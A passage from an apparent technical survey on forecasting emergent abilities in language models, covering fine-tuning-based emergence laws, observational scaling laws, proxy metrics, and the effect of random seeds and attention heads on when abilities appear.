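If the best small model has a loss of 2.0, a forecaster can observe the first three values and has to extrapolate to the last, which magnifies small errors. If the value for 250 examples were 2.12 instead of 2.105, a curve through the three points would give a forecast of 1.92 instead of 1.83.

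Real fits are steadier because they use more than three amounts of data. The researchers fit all the constants at once to the scores of every fine-tuned model, giving more weight to small amounts of data, which are closest to the few-shot case. They can also include the small models' few-shot scores, which are near chance but show that the rise hasn't happened yet. Including these scores requires an extra constant, because fine-tuning can raise a score slightly without teaching the task. On GSM8K, for example, always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6%.

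To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 100,000 sets of constants, favouring those that fit the data well, and looked at the spread of the resulting forecasts. This spread depends partly on a setting that controls how far a set of constants may fall short of the best fit. They had to tune this setting because the sampling was otherwise very unstable. As a check, they refitted the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data, which generally gave similar ranges.

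### Results on four tests

Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the researchers used CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. CommonsenseQA, whose curve had different shapes in Gadre's and Magnusson's experiments, looked emergent here, even under a continuous metric. The researchers fitted the law only to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find where the rise actually began. This took 78 fine-tuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA. MMLU has no proper training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions.

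| Test | Actual start of the rise (loss) | Forecast | 90% range | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

The forecasts in the table use all the small snapshots. The lead compares the first model past the jump with the weakest set of snapshots that still gave a successful forecast. Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it is within 0.1 nats of the actual value (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms). All four forecasts easily meet this standard, but the 90% range contains the actual value for only two.

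A difference of 0.1 nats in loss can represent a lot of compute. Snell and colleagues read the losses of Meta's LLaMA 2 models from a graph as 1.675 with 13 billion parameters and 1.575 with 34 billion, for the same amount of text. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute, which is more than the lead on CommonsenseQA or CoLA.

The paper doesn't compare the law with the simple forecast that the rise will begin just after the best small model. On CommonsenseQA, the first model past the jump used only 1.9 times as much compute as the best small snapshot. If OpenLLaMA's loss falls about as fast as LLaMA 2's, the simple forecast would be off by less than 0.07 nats and also count as a success. The method's forecasts for MMLU and GSM8K made without the later snapshots are therefore better evidence for it.

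The researchers also chose four tests on which they knew the larger models improved. The results therefore show that the law can predict where a jump occurs, but not how often it would predict one that never happens. The researchers compared alternative formulas on the same four tests, so the errors might be somewhat larger on a new test.

### What fails when the small models are too weak

To see how early the method works, Snell and colleagues refitted the law without the latest snapshots of the small model. The table gives the error of each forecast in nats.

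| Latest snapshots left out | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

On three of the tests, the forecasts become useless rather than gradually worse. The error of 2.217 on CoLA means the forecast loss was either about 4.05, far above the actual 1.83, or below zero, which is impossible. A forecaster would notice an error that large but might miss one of 0.6.

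The estimated uncertainty is a poor indicator of how wrong a forecast may be. For MMLU with three snapshots left out, 95% of the sampled forecasts were off by at least 0.5 nats, so the 90% range was far from the actual value.

GSM8K is an exception, although its lead of 3.9 times depends on counting the forecast that succeeded with four snapshots left out and ignoring the one that narrowly failed with three left out. The last three snapshots had just passed the point where the rise began, but their scores were below 3%, and nobody would have recognized them as the start of a jump.

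The forecasts probably failed because weak models need a lot of fine-tuning data before they improve at all. In the invented example, a forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.2 can't see where the rise begins when models are fine-tuned on 250 examples. The forecaster then has only two observed values to determine three constants, and has to extrapolate further. The real results fit this explanation. When the researchers kept every snapshot but left out the three smallest amounts of data, the error rose to 0.99 on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 on CoLA.

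The accuracy of the forecast also depends on chance. For each amount of data, the researchers fine-tuned on two different random samples. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.56 nats with only one set of samples and 0.04 with only the other, so someone who did half as many runs might have got either result.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute falls far short of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which spanned a thousandfold increase. But the emergence law, unlike OpenAI's formula, is meant for cases where ordinary prompting shows no progress, and choosing snapshots and data more carefully might extend its range.

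### Choosing training data and forecasting harder code

A developer could use such forecasts to compare training corpora without training a large model on each. The researchers tried this with the two versions of OpenLLaMA. Version 1 was trained on RedPajama, and version 2 on a mixture that also included filtered web pages and computer code. They measured both versions' loss on C4, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

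The law correctly forecast that version 2 would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than version 1. It predicted losses of 2.311 for version 2 and 2.254 for version 1, and the actual values were 2.318 and 2.226. The researchers took this as early evidence that the method can identify the better corpus, but a random guess would get a single comparison of two corpora right half the time. The versions also use different tokenizers, which can affect the loss per token, and a model that jumps at a higher C4 loss doesn't necessarily need less compute to reach the jump.

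A newer method for this purpose takes less compute and has been tested more broadly. Patel and colleagues measured models with only 4 million to 90 million parameters on worked solutions, without fine-tuning them, and used the results to rank 25 corpora for training a model with 1 billion parameters. The ranking was as accurate as one based on small models' test scores, which took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The method predicts which corpus is likely to be better, but not when an ability will appear.

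For a harder case, Snell and colleagues tested the LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With few-shot prompting, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again made the jump appear in weaker models. They used the law to predict that the few-shot rise would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Resampling gave a much wider range, from 225 to 830 billion.

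Nobody can check this forecast without a larger model trained on the same data, and Meta hasn't published one. The forecast also extends further than the method had in its tests, since a model with 325 billion parameters would take 4.6 times as much compute as the one with 70 billion. The experiment does show that the shift occurs on a difficult task and in larger models. Even if the forecast is right, it only gives the point where scores rise above zero, not where the model becomes a useful programmer.

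### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The method assumes that fine-tuning gives a small model the same improvement that scale would. But the model might learn something else, such as a shortcut that works on one test. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model may already recognize an irrelevant feature that correlates with the right answers, and may learn to rely on it during fine-tuning.

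*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a higher score after further training may mean either that the model gained a new ability or that it now uses an old one more reliably.

Snell and colleagues found some evidence for each side. On MMLU, they tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how each matrix of parameters can change. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, the most restricted form of LoRA adjusts only 6,000 numbers instead of 9 million. That form moved the jump about as far as full fine-tuning did, which suggests the small models were already close to having the ability.

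They also trained a short artificial prefix to put before each question, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The prefix improved the scores of models that were past the jump but didn't change where the jump occurred. If the weaker models had only needed to be told what to do, the prefix would probably have helped them too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers found longer prefixes hard to train and didn't test prompts with hundreds of worked examples. On CoLA, fine-tuning on all the data let even the earliest snapshots do the task, so it seems to have taught them the task rather than just told them what to do. CoLA was also the test with the largest error when they used every snapshot.

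An independent study supports the shift and suggests what fine-tuning may supply. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models that had scored at chance gained more than ten points, and the sudden jumps in performance with scale gradually disappeared as fine-tuning increased.

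Models trained after November 2023 gained much less. Before fine-tuning, they scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same compute. After it, there was no significant difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models had already been trained on similar tasks during pretraining. When the researchers rewrote two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a similar gap between old and new models appeared. So part of the jump on MMLU seems to come from learning the format, which a few hundred fine-tuning examples could plausibly teach.

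The emergence law can still be valid, because a larger model also has to learn the format to score well on the test. But a forecast of a jump on MMLU may predict when the model will learn to answer multiple-choice questions rather than when it will acquire the knowledge they test. The forecast also depends on the larger model being trained on the same kind of text as the small ones. If its developer adds practice questions to the pretraining data, the jump will probably come earlier than the law predicts.

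There may be a better way to tell revealing from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model has to absorb from the fine-tuning data:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 and finish at 0.1 after 1,000 examples. One has losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 on the first three examples and 0.1 on the rest, which gives a total of 2.4 nats. The other's loss falls linearly, which gives about 950 nats. Their losses before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already.

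Learning an answer format also produces a quick early drop, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens. They develop the measure with simplified theoretical examples and leave the experiments to a companion paper. Applying the measure to Snell's snapshots would show whether the forecasts fail mainly on tasks that fine-tuning has to teach.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the emergence law or a direct extension to other model families. Such a test would be useful, because every forecast that Snell and colleagues could check was for one of the two versions of OpenLLaMA. Van Adrichem and colleagues use hints, which, like fine-tuning, let small models show progress that ordinary prompts don't, but they forecast scores and not the start of a rise. Snell and colleagues doubt that the law would carry over to very different architectures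 or training methods, or that fine-tuning on one task would help as much with work that combines many skills, such as that of AI agents.

As with Du and colleagues' threshold, a developer can't simply take the loss at which a rise begins in one series of models and apply it to another. Even within one series, OpenLLaMA version 1, the rise in MMLU scores begins at a loss of 1.81 when measured on its training text and 2.23 when measured on C4.

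## Using other model families and related tasks as evidence

Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune small models again for every forecast, and their law covers one series of models at a time. It takes less work to use scores that other developers' models already have on other tests. Ye and colleagues' predictors relied on such scores and did well on an emergent task when the records included a similar task. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a scaling law from such scores and used it to predict the performance of stronger models than those they had fitted it to.

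### From eight benchmarks to three capability scores

Training compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different developers. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took almost ten times as much compute to train as Meta's smallest LLaMA, but did slightly worse on MMLU, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

Ruan and colleagues therefore describe each model by what it can do. They gathered results for 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA, and Winogrande and the multilingual XWinograd, which both test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. All 77 were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

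They reduced the eight scores to three by principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first is the one that varies most from model to model, and each later one varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. The method works well when the scores are correlated. If models that are 10 points better on MMLU are usually about 8 points better on ARC Challenge, one number can represent both scores.

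The first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Call the three numbers for model $m$ its capability scores, $S_m$. Two equations connect them to compute and to the score $y_m$ on some other task:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{y_m}{1-y_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

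In the first equation, capability is linear in the logarithm of training compute $C_m$. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each family $f$, so capability rises with compute at a different rate in each family. For the first component, the linear fit had an R² above 0.9 within each family. In the second equation, the task's score is a sigmoid function of capability, with constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ that depend on the task but not the family. Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve, but with one capability number instead of three.

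Since all families share the second equation, we can also express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the task. By the formula for word unscrambling, BLOOM's benchmark scores correspond to a Llama 2 model trained with about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of what BLOOM actually used. The formula then predicts that BLOOM will score about 5%, whereas putting BLOOM's actual compute into Llama 2's curve would give 28%.

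### The test on emergent tasks

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues took four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the performance of the other 30.

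On arithmetic, so many of those 47 models were nearly perfect that the test would have been trivial. The researchers cut the limit to a quarter, which left 30 models to fit and 47 to predict. They also dropped GSM8K from the capability scores because it requires arithmetic.

The predictions followed the rise well on all four tasks. A curve fitted to compute alone had much larger errors on the stronger models and didn't fit the weaker ones well either. To check that this didn't depend on the cutoff, the researchers varied the share of models they held back from 5% to 60%, and tried holding back the models with the highest accuracy instead of the most compute. Predictions from capability scores had a much lower overall error than those from compute alone in 7 of the 8 combinations of task and cutoff rule.

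The method did less well on converting text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the predicted curve didn't match the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their eight benchmarks covers the skills this task needs.

A compute cutoff also leaves some fairly capable models in the data used to fit the curve. Microsoft's Phi-2 used about a quarter of the permitted compute and scores 58% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Holding out models by accuracy is the stricter test, because the curve then has to extend from weak performance to strong.

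The comparison with compute also depends on pooling the model families, which is where compute predicts worst. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating accurately from compute within a single family typically takes at least five models, and even then the results varied. Forecasts for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series were good on one non-arithmetic task and bad on the other, and the same was true of Meta's OPT series on the two arithmetic tasks. Compute predicted average performance on BIG-bench Hard reasonably well even across families, which fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to forecast.

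### How a steep rise can look like a jump

Ruan and colleagues published the formula for each task, so one can calculate the fitted curves. The slope in this table is the same quantity as $k$ in Owen's sigmoid. The last two columns give each curve's height at the compute of two Llama 2 models.

| Task | Slope | Llama 2 compute for a score of 50% (FLOPs) | At 7 billion parameters | At 70 billion parameters |
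|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9% | 44% |
| Questions in Persian | 2.3 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 16% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.5 | 4.2 × 10²² | 84% | 99.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.2 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 46% | 88% |

Suppose a developer has three models on the subtraction curve, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last. They could score 0.03%, 6% and 94%, which looks like a sudden jump. If the developer also trained models between the last two, each with about 1.8 times the compute of the one before, those models would score 20%, 50% and 80%. The curve is the same in both cases, but the original three models are too far apart to show its middle.

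Ruan and colleagues argue that earlier studies of emergence had this problem, because a plot may have only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of scale. Combining models from many developers fills in the curve, even though few developers release enough sizes to do so alone.

The evidence for a continuous rise is the models with intermediate scores, which show that the ability comes in degrees. The fitted curve adds no evidence of continuity, since a sigmoid is continuous whatever the data look like. The intermediate scores don't rule out an abrupt change within one family, because the data include only a few sizes from most families. Even a continuous rise can be hard to predict if it is as steep as the one in subtraction.

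Two smooth curves can also produce an apparent threshold where they cross. The researchers fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to those with chain-of-thought prompts. Both curves are at 2% at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs of Llama 2 compute. With ordinary prompts, the curve rises to 6% at the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% at that of the 70-billion-parameter model, while the chain-of-thought curve rises to 17% and 61%. Chain-of-thought prompting would therefore seem to start working at a certain size, although neither curve changes abruptly.

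### Forecasts registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues fixed their formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. By September they had 20 new models from 8 families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions on the four emergent tasks remained accurate. On GSM8K with ordinary prompts, the predictions were somewhat inaccurate but still better than forecasts based on compute.

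This is some of the best evidence that emergent tasks can be predictable, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the formulas to suit the results. But the formulas predict one of a model's scores from its other scores, so the researchers had to run Llama 3.1 on MMLU and the other benchmarks before they could forecast how well it would unscramble words. They revised the paper in July 2024 to make this clearer. To forecast an untrained model, someone would first have to extrapolate its family's capability scores to the new amount of compute, and the published tests don't include the error from that step.

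The error might be large for tasks that depend on more than general capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* applied the same analysis to a public leaderboard and found that the highest score on the first component rose clearly with compute, while the highest scores on the second and third were almost flat. The subtraction formula gives the third component more than six times the weight of the first. The leaderboard uses other benchmarks, so its third component may not measure the same thing as the formula's, but a forecaster can't assume that every component grows with compute as steadily as the first.

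The method has a clear advantage for models whose training compute is secret. The researchers used it on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They fitted the curve to weaker models and accurately predicted GPT-4's results from its ordinary benchmark scores, among which programming scores were some of the most important. When they left the top fifth of the models on AgentBench out of the fit, instead of the top tenth, the predictions were somewhat too low.

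### Proxy tasks

Partway through training, a developer may want to know how well the finished model will do a task that the current model can't do yet. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing the current model on easier tasks that tend to correlate with the target ability. The target in that paper was the use of software tools, as measured by T-Eval.

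They began with 42 candidate tasks and used the scores of 17 pairs of models to find tasks that ranked models much as T-Eval did. Each pair consisted of a base model and a chat model built from it or a similar one. They then checked whether six of these tasks gave a reliable signal in small models. They trained five small models on different texts and three on the same text in different random orders. On a good proxy task, the choice of text should change the score much more than the random order does. They combined the scores on the six tasks, which include Chinese reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a weighted average.

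The researchers tested this average on five models, comparing their scores during pretraining with their T-Eval scores after fine-tuning. Ranking the models by the average put 1 of the 10 pairs in the wrong order, while ranking them by perplexity on the training text put 4 in the wrong order.

This is very weak evidence. Two of the five models were trained on 3.6 trillion tokens and the other three on 500 billion, so anyone who guessed that more training helps would get six of the ten pairs right. On the other four pairs, a random guess has a one in three chance of making at most one mistake. The comparison with perplexity also isn't quite fair, because one of the models was trained on text chosen for its low perplexity.

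The weights also seem to contain errors. For OCNLI, one of the sentence tasks, the paper gives a ratio of 0.88 between the two kinds of variation, but its printed scores give a ratio of about 31. The experiment tested only whether the proxy tasks rank training runs correctly, and none of its forecasts cover when or at what size a model will learn to use tools. Berti and colleagues nonetheless describe proxy tasks as a basis for understanding which skills will emerge at larger scales.

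### Proxy metrics

Patel and colleagues use the target task itself, but they give the model worked solutions and measure how well it predicts them. A model that would never find a solution may still be able to predict parts of one it is given. At each token they record ten statistics, such as whether the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely. They then weight the tokens in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare ones, which produces 80 measures they call proxy metrics.

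To rank the 18 reasoning models, the researchers chose a combination of metrics using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair of test benchmarks. The single metric that did best on the first four benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the models' scores on the other two. A combination of three metrics reached 0.78, and a combination of all 80 reached 0.81. The solutions came from three strong open models and included some wrong answers, so the method doesn't need perfect solutions.

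Their forecasts within a training run used snapshots of a single model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error (percentage points) | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Compute | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

The proxy metric had the smallest error on five of the ten tests, so it was better on average but not on every task. The curve converts the metric into accuracy, so a forecaster also has to predict the metric's later value. In a separate test, the researchers predicted that value across about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the metric's range. They leave open whether the same regularity holds across model sizes, which forecasting a larger model would require.

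### When borrowed evidence fails

One can fit the curve from capability to score only if some model already has at least a little of the ability. Ruan and colleagues found that their predictions were less certain when only a few models scored above chance, as on the questions in Persian. When they extended their work to a newer leaderboard, they left out the IFEval and MuSR benchmarks because no open model did well enough on them. A developer whose model leads the field has the same problem with every ability that no model has yet. Proxy metrics avoid this problem if an expert can write out solutions, but choosing the metrics still requires scores from other tasks.

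Leaked test questions can distort the capability scores. If the training text of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had included HellaSwag's questions, and this had raised its HellaSwag score by 10 points, the forecast for word unscrambling would rise from 44% to 58%, though the model would be no better at unscrambling. If the target task's questions leak instead, the forecast will be too low. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for leaks.

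The relation between capability and performance on the task can also change when developers train models differently. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the benchmark with the largest weight is XWinograd, which tests whether models can resolve pronouns in several languages. Scoring 10 points more on XWinograd, and the same on everything else, would raise a model's forecast from 50% to 97%, even though learning to resolve pronouns doesn't teach a model to subtract. The weight reflects which models in the sample happened to be good at both, so a developer who changed the training only by adding more multilingual text could get a badly wrong forecast.

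Training for long reasoning is a larger change and came after the 77 models in the study. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that newer models can score almost the same on a summary of many benchmarks and still differ greatly on one test.

Newer models also have far less complete results. Ruan and colleagues' method needs nearly every model to have scores on the same set of benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found 76.7% of the table empty, with some benchmarks reported for only two models. Two scores are too few to fit a curve with four or more constants. The paper's method, BenchPress, estimates a model's missing score from whatever other scores that model has, so it doesn't need a fixed set of benchmarks.

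## The same model trained with different random seeds

The forecasts described so far assume that things like size, training text and scores on other tests determine whether a model has an ability. But two training runs that match on all of these can still use different random seeds. On some tasks the seed alone determines whether a model succeeds, and on others it changes when the ability appears.

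### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers or attention heads (explained below) and trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their seed. At many sizes, the models split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. Adding a few layers or heads put a larger share of models in the high-accuracy group and also raised that group's accuracy.

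The smallest models all failed. Some runs began to succeed quite suddenly once models had two heads per layer or three layers, which the researchers take to be the minimum size for learning the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Someone who trained only one model near the minimum size would probably have concluded that models of that size can't do the task.

Here is an invented task on which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0:

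| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The success rate rises gradually, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 63% chance of seeing the score stay at 0, then jump to 90% and stay there, which looks like a textbook case of emergence. The jump might come at any size from the second to the fifth. There is another 35% chance that the score falls at some point as the models get larger.

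Even the average appears to jump if the sizes are far apart. With only sizes 1, 2 and 5, it goes from 4.5% to 18% to 81%.

Using the same seed number for every model size doesn't remove the randomness from a scaling curve. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same number produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each point on the curve is a separate random draw.

Changes in the share of successful runs can also explain why some scores get worse with scale and then recover. On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got wider. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, while the share of successful runs fell and then recovered.

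### Forecasting a probability

Suppose a forecaster knows everything in the table and has to predict the score of one model of size 3. The guess that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 36%, although no run will score 36%. This guess has an RMSE of 0.44, about nine times that of Ye and colleagues' best predictors on their random split, and knowing more about the effect of size would not reduce it.

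A more useful forecast is a 40% chance of scoring about 90% and a 60% chance of scoring about 0. One training run can't show whether the 40% was right. Checking it would require training many models of that size, or collecting many such forecasts for different tasks, and seeing whether successes occurred as often as forecast.

A few successful runs of a small model could also provide early evidence of an ability that most runs of that size lack. If 5% of runs succeed, a developer needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a model a tenth as large takes a hundredth of the compute, so the 60 runs would take 60% as much compute as training the large model. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance of success and the score of a successful run, but they don't test such a forecast on larger models. The approach also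 can't work with models below the minimum size for the ability. On the counting task, models with one layer failed to handle longer sequences whatever their width or seed.

### Evidence from language models

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

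When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training text, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some runs still failed this way, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The runs at 10% also split into two groups when measured by loss, a continuous metric, so the scoring rule didn't cause the split.

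The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better in every run with the 10% mixture. This fits the idea that larger models are more likely to succeed, but the larger model also trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for only two. The runs also weren't independent pretraining runs, since they all started from the same model with most of its weights intact. The experiment mostly shows that relearning an answer format can depend on the random seed.

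In another experiment, larger models were harder to predict individually. The researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

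On ordinary benchmarks the seed seems to matter less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, making 50 runs in total. Accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also performed at chance on four of the eight tests, so those tests couldn't reveal differences between seeds.

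*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much more variation in benchmark accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens, although HellaSwag was relatively stable. Accuracy still varied when the researchers kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' next-token predictions instead of test scores. Late in training, larger models with different seeds became more alike, while smaller ones never did. This suggests that the seed may matter less as models grow. However, agreement was strongest on frequent words and function words such as "the", so an ability that affects only a few rare tokens could still vary between seeds.

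There is little direct evidence about much larger models. van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but their snapshots aren't public.

### When abilities appear in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues tested the ten-seed Pythia runs on copying a repeated string, completing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list and identifying an indirect object. In the last task, for example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary".

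On these tasks too, the timing varied between seeds and larger models tended to learn earlier. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, though. If the true rate were 75%, all ten would still succeed about 6% of the time.

The timing is also approximate, because after step 512 the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. To find the first correct snapshot without testing them all, the researchers assumed that a model keeps any ability it gains, and they report that this held on their tasks. But Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia partly lost, late in training, its ability to match repeated text.

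Baherwani and colleagues trace these sudden gains to attention. A transformer's layers contain many attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and takes most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. When a model learned to copy the string, the patterns of two heads changed from nearly uniform to sharply focused, one on the preceding token and the other on the token that the model had to copy.

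To test whether such patterns caused the improvement, the researchers compared two neighbouring snapshots, one from just before the ability emerged and one from just after:

1. They ran the later snapshot on a prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the earlier snapshot on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
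3. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 with the largest effect.
4. They inserted the later patterns of those heads together.

The earlier snapshot then gave the right answer a much higher probability, closing most of the gap with the later snapshot. Nothing else in the model had changed, so the earlier snapshot could already do much of the remaining computation once information moved between the right tokens.

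This is good causal evidence for those prompts, but it may not apply as well to a whole task. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, which favours a large result. When they chose heads separately for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap between the sets was about five times chance, but barely above chance for one seed. The method also doesn't forecast the ability, because it inserts patterns from a model that already has it.

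*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides independent evidence from the indirect-object task. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the wrong name. At its lowest point, the official 160-million-parameter model chose the right name of the two only 32% of the time, although its loss on general text was still falling. The same dip occurred in all nine additional runs of that size. Some heads copied the repeated name before another head had learned to suppress it. Moving the suppressing head's final parameters into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement, depending on model size.

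Their results also show that whether a seed has an ability depends on the test. Baherwani and colleagues required the right name to be the most probable of all tokens, and found that most seeds at around 124 million parameters often lacked the ability. Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names, and by that standard the 160-million-parameter model ended up nearly perfect.

### Why larger models succeed more often

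Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. If each head had a 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 64 heads 96% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real tasks often need several heads to learn matching patterns.

Their experiments on artificial tasks support the idea that finding the pattern is the hard part. In one, a transformer had to predict successive rows of cells, where each cell's next value depended on its current value and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the three relevant cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps. Adding attention heads also helped, although on this task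 each head needed a minimum size.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible explanation. In its artificial experiments, small networks learned a little about a rare task each time it came up, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained more and built on it the next time. The researchers also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that contained invented tasks, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The study compares sizes, not seeds, but it could explain why success varies near the minimum size if small differences between runs determine whether a model retains enough to make progress.

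### Forecasting when a model will learn induction

A model capable of induction copies repeated sequences. If "Dr Okafor" has appeared in a text and "Dr" comes up again, it predicts "Okafor". Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer adds information to each token about the one before it. An induction head in a later layer then finds the token that previously followed "Dr" and raises its probability. Because the second head depends on the first, the appearance of a previous-token head can be an early sign of induction.

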